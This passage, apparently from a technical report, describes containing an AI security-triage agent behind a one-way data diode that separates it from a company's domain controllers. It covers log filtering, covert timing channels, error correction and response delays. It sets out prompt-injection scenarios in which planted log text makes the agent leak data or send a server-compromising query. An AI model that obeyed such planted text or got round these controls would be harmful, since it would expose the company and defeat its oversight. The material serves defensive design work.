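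The company can resolve the conflict by giving the enclave the same secrecy level as the logs and keeping the enclave's integrity level low. Sending a record to the enclave is then no longer a write down, so the link satisfies both models. But the ban on writing down then applies to anything that leaves the enclave for the ordinary network or the internet.

The enclave therefore needs its own limits on outgoing traffic. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log record, telling the agent to open a web address that contains the names of the administrators' workstations. The one-way link would deliver the record, and if the agent could reach the internet, its request would send the names to the attacker's web server. The company can block all outgoing connections by default and allow only a few, such as those that carry requests to the action broker and reports to analysts. Each exception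 is still a small write down, so the company should restrict what it can carry. A connection to a language model hosted by an outside provider is a much larger exception.

The limits on outgoing traffic will probably be firewall rules, which are weaker than the hardware protecting Tier 0 from changes. Stronger protection against changes is reasonable because write access would give an attacker immediate control of Tier 0, while leaked logs would help the attacker plan a way in.

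The Biba model also restricts what Tier 0 staff do with the agent's work. If an administrator opens the agent's report on a privileged access workstation, a high-integrity system is reading low-integrity data, so administrators should read these reports on their office computers. The one-way link satisfies the model, but Tier 0 as a whole cannot, because the company's domain controllers process logon requests from ordinary machines.

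### Why the agent cannot write to Tier 0

The case for the one-way link rests on three premises:

1. The link is the only connection between the enclave and Tier 0.
2. The link carries signals outward only.
3. To write to a Tier 0 system, the agent has to get a signal into Tier 0.

If the premises are true, the agent cannot write to Tier 0. This holds however capable the agent is and whatever instructions it has received, because none of the premises depends on its behaviour. An attacker who controls every machine in the enclave cannot write to Tier 0 either.

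The claim that the link is the only connection is the most likely to be false. A forgotten maintenance cable would make it false, as would a route from the enclave through an ordinary machine to a domain controller. Story and den Besten's test set-up shows how easily a second connection can appear. They joined two computers with a data diode, but also connected them directly with an Ethernet cable so that the sender could control the receiver during experiments. Both computers were on the campus network too. This was sensible in a laboratory for measuring transfers, but a company that copied the arrangement for its log collector would get no protection from the diode.

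Story and den Besten watched the activity lights on the converters to check that their test data went through the diode. A company needs a different check, because it has to know every route traffic could take, including unused ones. It can trace the cables, list the network interfaces on both sides, and try to reach Tier 0 from the enclave. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a complete inventory, because the tester may have missed an open route.

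People can also carry information inward. Chan and Zhou assume that when analysis outside a protected industrial network shows that something inside should change, someone will pass the message on. Similarly, an administrator may read the agent's report and change a setting on a domain controller, so the agent influences Tier 0 without writing to it. If an attacker has manipulated the agent, the administrator's judgement is the only protection left.

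The claim that the link carries signals only outward fails if the product is a software diode, if an installer connects it backwards, or if the vendor has added a return channel. Chan and Zhou consider it "highly uncertain" whether a diode keeps its advantages over a firewall once someone adds such a channel. They also report that data diodes are the only devices to have reached EAL7, the highest grade in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. This independent certification covers the device but not how a company installs it, so it supports the claim about the link's direction but not the claim that there is no other connection.

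Writing to a machine requires an inward signal almost by definition, because the agent cannot choose what changes on a machine unless some effect of its choice reaches that machine. The nearest thing to an exception is malicious software that someone planted in Tier 0 earlier, which could make changes on a schedule without receiving any signal. The person who planted it, not the agent, would have chosen those changes. The company would still have a serious problem, but a one-way link to the enclave is not designed to solve it.

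### A read-only query that takes over the server

Read-only access can fail even when every permission is correct. Suppose the company replaces the one-way link with a read-only account for the agent on a domain controller. When the agent searches for the help-desk account, the server's software has to interpret the request before answering.

An attacker who knows of a flaw in that software uses prompt injection to make the agent send a malformed search. The search corrupts the server's memory, and the server starts running instructions hidden in the request. These instructions run with the server's privileges, which on a domain controller include control of every account. The permission check does not help, because it governs which requests the agent's account may make, and the attacker's code is now running as the server.

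Installing updates promptly reduces this risk, but it cannot remove flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. Story and den Besten write that attackers have traditionally saved such flaws for valuable targets, and they warn that AI is now speeding up the discovery of these flaws. A domain controller is a valuable target in any company. Read-only queries can also do damage without exploiting a flaw, since enough resource-intensive searches could slow a domain controller until people cannot log on.

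A firewall would not stop the malformed search if its rules allowed the agent to send searches. Some firewalls inspect the content of requests, but they would block this one only if they recognised the attack. With a one-way link, the agent searches a copy of the records in the enclave. The same flaw might let an attacker take over the server that holds the copy, but the attack could not continue into Tier 0 through the link.

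The link does not similarly protect the enclave from Tier 0, because a malformed record could exploit a flaw in the software that receives it. The company should therefore expect that an attacker may eventually take over the enclave, which is another reason to limit its outgoing traffic.

### Acknowledgements as a reverse channel

With a one-way link, the sender gets no confirmation that a record arrived. Engineers may want to let acknowledgements back through, but the timing of even a tiny acknowledgement that only confirms receipt can carry information. Timing used this way is a covert channel, which is a way to communicate through a feature that nobody intended for communication.

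In a classic study at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Kang and Moskowitz examined messages sent from a less secret system, Low, to a more secret one, High. Low could send without acknowledgements, a method they call blind write-up, but it would not know when to resend a lost message. If High did send acknowledgements, a malicious program on High could pass secrets to a partner program on Low by delaying them.

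In their example, messages wait in a buffer between the two systems. The programs first let the buffer fill, so that Low gets an acknowledgement only when High removes a message. High then removes a message after time t to signal a 0, or after 2t to signal a 1. Let N(k) be the number of different sequences that High can send in time k. The last signal took either t or 2t, so:

N(k) = N(k − t) + N(k − 2t)

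This is the pattern of the Fibonacci numbers, so N(k) grows by a factor of about 1.618 in each interval t. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor divided by t, or about 0.69/t bits per unit of time. With more than two possible delays, the capacity rises towards 1/t. If the shortest delay were one millisecond, High could leak almost 700 bits a second with two delays, and at most 1,000 with any number of delays.

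Kang and Moskowitz designed a device called the pump to reduce this leak. The pump stores each message in its own buffer and acknowledges it from there, so Low does not normally wait for High. It also adds a random delay to each acknowledgement, and adjusts the average delay to match how quickly High has recently been accepting messages. If High slows down to send a signal, later acknowledgements therefore also slow down on average. When no malicious program is present, the pump has almost no effect on performance.

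Kang and Moskowitz calculate that a pump whose buffer holds n messages cuts the maximum capacity to less than 1/n of the original. With a buffer of 100 messages, the 1,000 bits a second in the example would fall below 10. An 800-bit message, about 100 characters of text, would take more than 80 seconds instead of at least 0.8. That is still enough capacity for a short command. The bound is not fully proven, because for one of the three attacks they examined, they considered a complete analysis too complicated and relied partly on judgement.

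The Laboratory later built working versions of the Pump. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) traces the idea to the need to copy data between systems securely and reliably. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck) later reviewed more than ten years of the work.

Acknowledgements could carry secrets out of the Laboratory's protected system, but in the example company they would travel from the enclave into Tier 0, where they could carry commands. Timing alone cannot change a domain controller, because some program in Tier 0 has to read the delays as a message and act on it. The channel would therefore mainly help an attacker who had already planted a program in Tier 0 and wanted to control it from the enclave.

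Ordinary acknowledgements carry a more direct risk. Software on the Tier 0 side has to interpret each acknowledgement packet, and a malformed one could exploit a flaw in that software, just as a malformed search could. A trusted device like the pump could prevent this by producing every acknowledgement itself in a fixed format, but the company would then depend on that device's software, and the link would no longer carry signals outward only.

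The company does not let acknowledgements through. For programs that expect them, its transfer software can use the method Chan and Zhou describe, in which a proxy on the sending side imitates the receiver and confirms each message, so no signal has to cross back from the enclave. But the log collector then gets a confirmation even when a record is lost on the way, and the agent may later search for that record and find nothing.

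## Building a one-way telemetry path

Most logging software cannot use a data diode on its own, because it waits for the receiver to acknowledge what it sends. The example company therefore needs software on both sides of the diode to handle the acknowledgments that cannot cross it. It also has to plan for lost records, because the agent enclave cannot send Tier 0 a request to retransmit them.

### Guidance written for industrial systems

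CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends a similar arrangement for factories and utilities. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical processes, such as water treatment or power distribution. CISA wrote the document with eight other national agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, and published it on 3 December 2025.

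The agencies prefer "push-based or brokered architectures", which give the AI system no lasting access to the protected network. In a push-based design, the protected network starts each transfer and sends the data out. In a brokered design, an intermediary service takes data from one side and delivers it to the other. Where data must cross into a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers". They do not define the term, but it presumably means storage between the two networks that holds data in transit and lets someone check what passed through.

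The agencies wrote only about operational technology, so applying their advice to Tier 0 is an inference. Their reasoning applies fairly well because in both cases an attacker who takes over a few systems can do severe damage, people outside need data from those systems, and an attacker may manipulate the AI that reads the data. But the one-way link removes a smaller share of the danger for the example company than it might for a power plant, because the company's domain controllers still have to answer 4,000 ordinary machines.

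The agencies also suggest sending out "features or summaries" instead of all the data. An hourly average may be enough to predict when a generator will need repair. A summary would probably leave out the rare combinations of account and machine that a triage agent looks for, so the company sends individual records without the fields that triage does not need.

One-way transfer suits this agent because it reads a lot and seldom acts, but it would not suit an agent that controls equipment in real time. Uptime Intelligence's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents adjusted the cooling of computer racks in under 10 seconds, where the ordinary controls took three to five minutes. Uptime Intelligence thinks such fast control probably needs a continuous two-way connection.

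### One logon record on its way out

When one of the company's domain controllers records a logon attempt by the help-desk account, it pushes the record to the log collector, opening the connection itself. The company could have the collector fetch records instead, but the collector would then need a credential that gives it access to every domain controller.

The domain controller and the collector are both in Tier 0, so they use an ordinary two-way connection, and the domain controller can resend any record the collector misses. The collector stores each record unchanged on its disk and prepares a copy for the enclave.

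| Stage | Where it happens | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding | Domain controller | Windows sends the record to the collector |
| Collection | Log collector | The collector stores the original |
| Filtering | Log collector | A filter removes secrets from a copy |
| Numbering | Log collector | The copy gets a sequence number, and a signature covers it |
| Sending | Log collector | A proxy puts the copy into packets and sends them twice |
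| Crossing | One-way link | Light carries the packets to the enclave |
| Receiving | Agent enclave | A second proxy drops duplicates, restores the order and looks for gaps |
| Storage | SIEM in the enclave | The agent can search the record but not change it |

The filter and the sending proxy run on the collector because anything that handles unfiltered Tier 0 records has to be in Tier 0. Running them on separate machines would add to the 40 the company already protects.

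Only the receiving proxy's account can add records to the SIEM. The SIEM enforces this limit and the agent's read-only access in software, so both are weaker than the diode.

### Removing secrets

Some records contain secrets by accident. A record of a program starting may contain a password, and so may a record of a failed logon if the user typed the password into the account name field. The agent does not need these secrets to judge an alert, and an attacker who manipulates the agent could use them. CISA and its partners advise organisations not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially externally hosted ones.

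A filter can search for patterns, such as the word "password" followed by a value, or a string with the length and characters of a known type of key. This kind of filter misses any secret in a form that nobody anticipated. A stricter filter keeps only the permitted fields for each type of record. For a logon, those might be the account, the originating machine, the time and the outcome. If a software update adds a new field, the filter drops it until someone approves it.

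The company uses a list of permitted fields, then searches any remaining free text for patterns. Command lines are the hardest case. Dropping them would be safest, but they often show what an intruder was trying to do. The company could send only the program's name and leave its arguments in Tier 0. An analyst who needs the arguments would have to ask a Tier 0 administrator.

The filter also has to put something in place of each secret it removes. A fixed marker reveals the least. A keyed hash preserves more evidence:

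code = H(k, x)

Here x is the secret, k is a key that stays in Tier 0, and H is a function that turns both into a short code from which nobody can practically recover x. The same password always produces the same code, so the agent can see that two machines used the same password without learning what it was. If H did not use a key, an attacker could run a list of common passwords through it and look for matching codes.

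Some secrets will still get past a filter of this kind and reach the enclave. The filter may also miss instructions planted for the agent, since they can look like ordinary text.

The filter runs inside Tier 0 and reads text that outsiders partly control, such as the account names they try to log on with. If the filter has a flaw, an attacker could use a malicious account name to take over the collector. The company should keep the filter small and run it under an account with no administrative rights.

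### Two connections in place of one

A TCP connection begins with a three-step exchange in which the caller asks to connect, the other side agrees, and the caller confirms. Chan and Zhou explain how a pair of proxies can carry out the two halves of this exchange separately.

The sending proxy imitates the receiver and completes the opening exchange with the logging software. A component that Chan and Zhou call a protocol breaker repackages the data for the one-way link and can also encrypt it. On the other side, the receiving proxy acts as the client, opening a new TCP connection to the SIEM and delivering the data. The SIEM sends its acknowledgements to the receiving proxy, which does not forward them.

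The data travels between the proxies as datagrams, usually over UDP. Datagrams are self-contained packets that a computer can send without a connection or an acknowledgement. ANSSI's *Getting started* gives an example using lidi, the French agency's open-source program for data diodes. The sending half of lidi accepts a TCP connection and emits UDP datagrams, and the receiving half turns these back into a TCP stream. Both halves can run on one computer, so a company can test the software before it has a diode, though this setup doesn't guarantee one-way traffic.

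Before a computer sends data to another on a local network, it normally requests the other's hardware address. The receiver can't reply across a diode, so Story and den Besten entered its address on the sender by hand. Some programs instead address their datagrams to every machine on the link.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and gap alarms

The collector numbers the filtered records consecutively. For example, if the receiving proxy gets record 48,119 and then record 48,123, it waits briefly in case the three missing records arrive late, then raises an alarm if any are still missing.

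*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) sets out an internet standard that combines numbering with digital signatures, because numbers alone do not show whether someone has altered a record. At intervals, the sender issues a signature block containing the hashes of up to 99 earlier messages and the number of the first one. Any change to a message produces a different hash. The receiver computes the hash of each message and compares it with the signed list. An intact message matches its listed hash, while a listed hash with no match means that the message was lost or someone changed it.

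Signature blocks can get lost too, so the sender numbers them and sends each one several times. Kelsey and colleagues suggest issuing a block within 30 seconds of its first message and resending it five times if an organisation wants to verify most messages within a minute. Message numbers start again from 1 when the sender restarts, so each block also contains a session number that should rise with every restart. This lets the receiver distinguish a restart from a large gap or from replayed old messages.

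The company has to filter records before signing them, because removing a password afterwards would change the hash. Kelsey and colleagues allow a separate program to sign on behalf of the machines that wrote the messages, so the collector can sign for all of Tier 0. Its signature proves what the collector sent, but doesn't quite prove what a domain controller originally wrote.

The standard fits a one-way link imperfectly. Kelsey and colleagues recommend an encrypted connection over UDP, but setting one up requires an exchange in both directions, so the company has to use UDP. It also has to make sure the link does not truncate long messages, since a truncated message fails the check. The standard dates from 2010 and requires support for SHA-1, a hash function that researchers have since broken. The company should choose SHA-256, which the standard allows.

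The receiver can detect a missing record number only when a later one arrives. If the fibre breaks after record 48,119, nothing more arrives, and the receiver cannot distinguish the break from a period with no events. The sender therefore transmits a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals to show that it is still working. ANSSI's *Command line parameters* gives defaults of one heartbeat every 5 seconds and a warning after 10 seconds without one. lidi's *Timers*, which documents a modified version of the program, gives 1 and 2 seconds. The warning can appear only on the receiving side, because the sender cannot detect whether a receiver exists.

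The company puts the number of the latest record in each heartbeat. If the last few records of a burst disappear, the next heartbeat reveals the loss within seconds.

The collector's heartbeats do not show whether logs are still reaching it. If an intruder stops the log forwarder on one domain controller, the collector will keep sending heartbeats and unbroken sequence numbers. The collector therefore also reports when it last received logs from each Tier 0 machine, and the enclave raises an alarm if a normally busy machine stops sending them.

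The alarms go to human analysts, who can telephone a Tier 0 administrator and ask for the missing records. The agent also needs to be told when records are missing, because agents in the triage tests described earlier often took an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. The SIEM should therefore attach a notice to the results of any search that covers a gap in the records.

*Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, from the diode vendor OPSWAT, lists time synchronisation among the common failures, along with packet loss and buffer overflow. Computers usually set their clocks by querying a time server and waiting for the reply, so the enclave cannot get the time from the domain controllers over a one-way link. The receiving proxy can keep each record's original time and add the time of arrival. If the difference between the two gradually changes, one of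 the clocks is probably drifting.

### A $70 diode and 10,000 transfers

Story and den Besten tested whether their $70 diode and free software could make a reliable one-way link. The diode consists of two converters that join copper network cable to optical fibre and a splitter that divides a light beam in two. They write that some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

An ordinary network converter transmits only when it detects light from a partner, and the receiver in a diode sends none. Story and den Besten therefore used a splitter to send half of the sender's light to the receiver and the other half back into the sender's own input. The sender detects its own light and starts transmitting.

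They connected two small Linux computers through the diode and sent 1 gigabit of random data per transfer, with 10,000 transfers for each configuration. A transfer succeeded only if the data arrived without errors. To find out where packets were lost, they wrote a baseline program with no protection against loss, which failed in 18,484 of 400,000 transfers.

A slow receiving program, not the fibre, caused 99.99% of the packet loss. The operating system holds incoming packets in a buffer until the program reads them. By default, this buffer held only 213 kilobytes, or about 3.4 milliseconds of data at 500 Mbit/s. If the program paused for longer, for example to write data out, the buffer overflowed and the operating system discarded packets.

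Transfers were more reliable when the program read from the network in one thread and wrote the data out in another. Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the program had fewer to handle. At full speed, the baseline program's success rate rose from 9.85% with the smallest packets to 99.95% with the largest. With large packets, a separate writing thread and a limit of 500 Mbit/s, all 10,000 transfers succeeded, in an average of 2.45 seconds.

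Sending data more slowly could make transfers less reliable. When a single thread did both the reading and the writing, 32.62% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s, compared with 99.61% at full speed. A company therefore has to test at the speed it will use.

Story and den Besten then tested three existing programs and one they had written themselves, called pydiode:

| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
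|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast, no error correction, full speed | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, strongest error correction tested, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, default error correction | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% extra repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, data sent once, full speed | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, data sent twice, full speed | 100% | 2.35 s |

Netcat is a general-purpose tool with no protection against loss, and it waits one second before treating a transfer as finished. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never stopped by itself, and Story and den Besten had to terminate it after 60 seconds. According to the modified version's documentation, lidi abandons a whole session when it loses one block of data. A company using lidi for a continuous log stream would need short sessions and a way to restart the receiver.

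These success rates overstate the harm to a log stream in one respect, because a single lost packet counted as a failed transfer, while the company would lose only the records in that packet. Even the 100% success rate doesn't rule out failures. With none in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At its planned peak, the company produces 1 gigabit of telemetry in roughly a minute, so that rate would mean a failure about every two and a half days. The company therefore needs numbering and gap alarms even with the most reliable configuration.

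Long runs also exposed faults in the computers. Story and den Besten repeated some tests on Apple Mac minis, which crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of repeated large transfers. They point out that vendors of commercial diodes do not publish reliability figures, so no comparison is possible yet.

The company can test the software on a $70 diode it builds itself, with no connection to Tier 0. For the real link, it may prefer a product with independent certification, or at least a receiver with its transmitter removed instead of taped over. In production, it must also leave out the Ethernet cable that joined the test computers, because with that cable in place the path is no longer guaranteed to be one-way.

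### Forward error correction

Forward error correction means sending extra data from which the receiver can rebuild lost packets. In a simple version, the sender combines three packets of equal length, A, B and C, into a fourth:

P = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

The symbol ⊕ compares two packets bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If B goes missing, the receiver can recover it from the others:

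B = A ⊕ C ⊕ P

One extra packet can repair any single loss in the group, but not two. Stronger codes produce r repair packets from k data packets, and any k of the k + r packets are enough to rebuild the data. The reliable UDPcast setting added 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets. This increased traffic by 25%, and the data could be rebuilt after the loss of any 32 of the 160 packets.

Pydiode uses plain repetition. It collects 100 packets into a chunk and sends the whole chunk twice. This doubles the traffic, but the two copies of each packet are 100 packets apart, so losing up to 100 packets in a row can destroy only one copy of any packet. Sending each packet twice in a row would use the same capacity, but two consecutive losses could destroy both copies.

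The spacing matters because Story and den Besten found that losses came in clusters. The longest run of lost packets in their Mac tests was 80. One Linux trial lost 109 packets that were adjacent or close together. The default chunk isn't sure to survive that many losses, so a cautious company would use longer chunks.

Experts differ on how much error correction a diode needs. Chan and Zhou call it especially important because industrial sites are noisy places for data transmission. Story and den Besten found it neither necessary nor sufficient in their set-up, where the main problem was the receiver's speed. Decoding takes computing time, which can slow the receiver and cause further losses. Error correction also fails when too many packets are lost together. With UDPcast's weakest error correction, transfers that succeeded despite a buffer overflow had typically lost 7 packets, and those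 that failed had typically lost 238. Story and den Besten advise reducing losses first and repairing them second, which seems right for a short fibre between two racks.

According to lidi's *Performance and fiability parameters*, the error-correcting code that lidi uses may also fail to detect corrupted packets and may rebuild the wrong data from them. The remedy is to leave on the operating system's own check, which discards damaged packets so that lidi treats them as lost.

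The company chooses repetition, partly because it needs less software. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and uses only Python's standard library. Lidi has 3,592 lines but relies on outside libraries with another 887,355 lines. The sending half runs inside Tier 0, so the domain controllers' security depends on every library it uses. Story and den Besten wrote Pydiode and have an interest in it, but anyone can check their line counts.

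### The company's load

The company plans for a peak of 2,000 events per second, each 1 kilobyte long:

2,000 × 1,000 bytes × 8 bits = 16,000,000 bits per second = 16 Mbit/s

Sending everything twice takes 32 Mbit/s, about 3% of a gigabit link's capacity. The peak estimate is generous compared with the average rate in the Los Alamos data, about 1,600 events per machine per day. At that average rate, the company's 4,040 machines would produce only about 75 events per second.

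The low rate also gives the receiver more time to empty its buffer. At 32 Mbit/s, a 213-kilobyte buffer holds about 53 milliseconds of data. The company administers the receiving machine, so it can raise the buffer to the 8.4 megabytes that Story and den Besten also tested, which would hold about two seconds. These are upper limits, because the operating system uses part of the buffer for bookkeeping. Story and den Besten never limited the speed to less than 500 Mbit/s, so the company still has to run its own test.

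An attacker might try to overload the link, for instance by causing a flood of failed logons to hide a successful one. If the company limits the sender to 500 Mbit/s and sends everything twice, the link can carry about 31,000 events per second, more than 15 times the planned peak. Events above that rate wait on the collector's disk, so they are delayed but not lost.

The SIEM may be slower than the link because it indexes every record for searching. The receiving proxy therefore writes records to its own disk first, and a separate program passes them to the SIEM. If that program also logs what it passes on, the disk is the kind of audited staging buffer CISA and its partners recommend.

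Spare capacity can partly compensate for the missing return path. The collector could send every record a third time an hour later, which would raise the peak load to 48 Mbit/s. The receiving proxy would discard duplicates, and the enclave would recover from any outage shorter than an hour without anyone requesting a resend. After a longer outage, an analyst would have to telephone a Tier 0 administrator to request one. A full day of records at the peak rate is about 173 gigabytes, which the collector could resend in under two hours while still carrying live records.

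## Delay, and the questions the agent can no longer ask

Records reach the example company's agent slightly later over the one-way link than they would over an ordinary connection, but the extra delay is small compared with the other delays in responding to an alert. The agent can search whatever Tier 0 has already sent but cannot ask for more, so it also loses some evidence, which is harder to make up for than the delay.

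### Adding up the delay

Google Cloud's *Optimize detection and reporting performance* divides the time to detect an attack into three delays: from the event to its arrival in the SIEM, from arrival to alert, and from alert to the moment an analyst takes the case. The company also wants to know how long an attacker stays connected, so it adds the steps that follow. It splits up the first delay to see how much the link contributes:

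total = collection + batching + transfer + indexing + detection + analysis + approval + execution

Collection takes a record from a domain controller to the log collector and through the filter. Batching is the wait while the collector groups records before sending them. Indexing makes a record searchable in the SIEM, and detection is the wait until the relevant rule next runs.

At the planned peak of 16 Mbit/s, ten seconds of events total 160 Mbit. The collector sends them at 500 Mbit/s, so they cross the link in 160 / 500 = 0.32 seconds, and the second copy takes another 0.32 seconds. The other values below are illustrative.

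| Stage | Time for the 02:14 alert |
|---|---|
| Collection | 2 s |
| Batching | 10 s |
| Transfer, both copies | 0.64 s |
| Indexing | 10 s |
| Detection, with a rule that runs every minute | 60 s |
| Agent's analysis | 30 s |
| Human approval | 300 s |
| Execution | 5 s |
| Total | about 418 s, or 7 minutes |

Approval takes 72% of the total. The link adds only batching and transfer, which come to 10.6 seconds, or 2.5%. If the collector sent a batch every second, the link would add little more than one second. A company that wants a faster response should look first at its approvals and its detection rules.

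The 30 seconds for analysis are enough for several searches. Vallabhaneni and colleagues timed their own system over 100 runs, and it took about 4 seconds to get from alert to recommendation. A small language model took up nearly all of that time writing the explanation. Every component ran on one machine, so the test involved almost no network delay. The alert itself took another 2.3 seconds, mostly because the rule needed 25 events and the test supplied 10 a second.

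The paper's abstract includes human approval in the 6.3-second median, but the paper's breakdown by stage has no approval step and ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. The median therefore seems to measure the time before a human starts to consider the case.

### Published delays for SIEM products

Microsoft Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, runs on the log service Azure Monitor. Microsoft's *Log data ingestion time in Azure Monitor* gives an average delay of less than 10 seconds, counted from the moment a machine creates a record. An earlier edition of the page gave 20 seconds to 3 minutes. Ten seconds cannot cover the whole period, because the program that collects logs on each machine uploads them only every 30 seconds to 2 minutes. The lower figure probably describes processing after the record arrives.

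Detection rules often add more delay than indexing. The table combines Microsoft's figures for Sentinel with figures for Google Security Operations from Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*.

| Product and type of rule | Published delay |
|---|---|
| Sentinel, near-real-time rule | Runs every minute, with a 2-minute delay |
| Sentinel, scheduled rule | 5-minute delay, plus the wait for the next run |
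| Google, rule about a single event | Typically within 5 minutes of arrival |
| Google, rule that combines events | Runs every 10 minutes or every hour, less often for periods over 48 hours |
| Google, rule about an event that did not happen | Waits at least an hour |

The company's rule for more than 25 logons in 10 seconds combines events, so Google's product would probably run it no more than once every 10 minutes. The company can avoid the wait by counting logons in the receiving proxy as they arrive, before the SIEM indexes them. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system also counts events in the raw stream.

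The one-hour wait also matters because the company relies on alarms for machines that stop sending logs. Google's product waits so late records have time to arrive before it treats them as missing. The company should run these heartbeat alarms in the receiving proxy, which can react within seconds.

Late records can escape detection. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes and examines events from the last five minutes. An event that arrives two minutes late can miss the first run because it has not arrived yet, and miss the second because it is too old. Splunk describes the same problem in its own SIEM and lets customers select records by arrival time, although this may slow the search. Google Cloud's product catches such records in later runs, but slowly. In one of its examples, a record arrives an hour late and the alert comes about five hours after the event.

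This affects the company's plan to send a third copy of every record an hour later. After an outage, that copy may be the first to arrive, and a rule that selects records by event time, the time written in each record, would ignore it. The company should select records by arrival time but measure the 10 seconds by event time. If it measured them by arrival time, records covering 10 seconds but arriving together in a batch would look like a burst.

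All these figures come from cloud services. The enclave has no open route to the internet, so the company would probably run its own SIEM, which may be faster, and it needs to measure the delay itself. It can subtract the time a record was created from the time it became searchable, and look at the slowest 5% as well as the average. Clock errors would distort the result, and a record with no time zone can appear hours late even if it arrived immediately.

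### How fast intruders move

The best-known measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, which CrowdStrike defines as the time between first access and lateral movement to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The company says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes a case from the same research in which data theft began within four minutes of first access.

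Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* measures how quickly criminals who specialise in breaking into networks hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Both publishers profit from concern about fast attacks, since CrowdStrike sells security software and Google sells security products and the services of Mandiant, its incident-response business. Their figures come from investigations that outsiders cannot check, and their cases are not a random sample of intrusions. The figures are still the most recent available, and no publisher without a similar financial interest sees as many cases.

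The 22-second figure measures the handover from the first group to the second. According to Google Cloud, the handover is short because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware or remote connection during the break-in. The figure does not show how long the second group then takes to do damage, so it is not the time a defender has to respond.

With the illustrative values, the company responds in 7 minutes, which is well within the average breakout time but too slow for the theft that began within four minutes. Removing the approval step cuts the total to about 2 minutes, which would be fast enough for the four-minute case but not the 27-second one. To respond in less than 27 seconds, the company would also have to drop the agent's analysis. A fixed rule in the receiving proxy, with batches sent every second, could isolate a machine in about 8 seconds.

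The margin over the average can also disappear, for example if the approver is asleep at 02:14. If approval takes 20 minutes and the detection rule runs every 10 minutes, the total delay reaches about 31 minutes.

Even with a 7-minute response, the company may not stop the attacker before breakout. CrowdStrike measures breakout time from first access, but the company's 7 minutes start at the burst of logons, which was itself an attempt at lateral movement. The remote-administration tool had started on the workstation four minutes earlier. An alert for that event would have given the company more time than any improvement to the link.

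Some intruders are slow. Mandiant reports that in 2025 the median time an attacker spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities. Saving five minutes makes little difference against such an intruder. The company needs old records instead, because half of the intrusions Mandiant measured went undiscovered for more than 14 days.

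### Questions that need a live machine

An agent with direct access to a domain controller could ask which programs are running, which accounts are logged on, and whether a suspicious account still belongs to an administrators' group. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' agent works roughly this way, since two of its five possible actions are queries to Active Directory and to the endpoint-protection product. An agent behind the one-way link can only search the copy of the logs for evidence of the answers.

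A log records events, but an investigator often needs to know a machine's current state. Suppose the records show that an account joined the domain administrators' group at 02:31. If the agent finds no record of its removal, the account is probably still a member, but a removal record may have been lost or delayed. A query to the domain controller would show whether the account is still in the group.

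Other evidence never appears in ordinary logs. A memory image is a copy of everything in a machine's working memory, and it can reveal malicious code that was never saved to disk. Restarting the machine usually destroys this evidence. Cai and colleagues say security teams also use recordings of network traffic, traces of the requests that programs make to the operating system, and Windows snapshots of earlier file versions. The agent has any of this evidence for Tier 0 only if someone decided in advance to export it.

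The agent also cannot ask for a missing log. Even if the collector still has the original record on disk, the agent must decide without it or pass the case to a human.

Cai and colleagues treat late alerts and missing sources as normal in security operations, so even an agent with full access would have gaps in its evidence. That agent could fill some of them by requesting more data, but the agent in the enclave can do so only for the 4,000 ordinary machines. For example, the company can allow the enclave agent to request a list of the programs running on a laptop. The action broker would collect the list and add it to the telemetry without connecting to Tier 0.

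### Replacing the lost questions

**Exporting more in advance** is the simplest remedy. The company could send full command lines, more types of Windows events, and summaries of network traffic. Storage would not cost much. At the average rate in the Los Alamos data, all 4,040 machines would produce about 6.5 gigabytes a day, or 583 gigabytes over 90 days. Microsoft claims that filtering and sampling can reduce log volume by 40–70%. A company that gave up such filtering would store 1.7 to 3.3 times as much, still less than 2 terabytes.

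Sampling would save some of that space, but it could harm triage. Microsoft suggests keeping every error and security event while sampling routine successes. The agent uses routine successful logons to judge whether an account has used a machine before. If most of them are missing, ordinary behaviour will look rare.

The larger drawback of exporting more data is that any additional field may carry secrets or planted instructions. The company should add a field when its analysts can name a past alert that the field would have helped resolve.

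Scheduled snapshots can restore some of the agent's knowledge of a machine's current state. Each Tier 0 machine could export a list of its running programs, open network connections, logged-on accounts and privileged group members every 15 minutes. If each list takes up 1 megabyte, 40 machines produce 3.8 gigabytes a day. The agent's view of a machine is then at most about 15 minutes old, but anything that lasts less than 15 minutes can start and end between snapshots. A program that runs for three minutes has a 20% chance of appearing in one.

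A collector inside Tier 0 could also take a snapshot whenever an event matches a simple rule, such as any change to the domain administrators' group. The rule runs inside Tier 0, so nothing has to travel inward. However, someone has to think of the triggering events beforehand.

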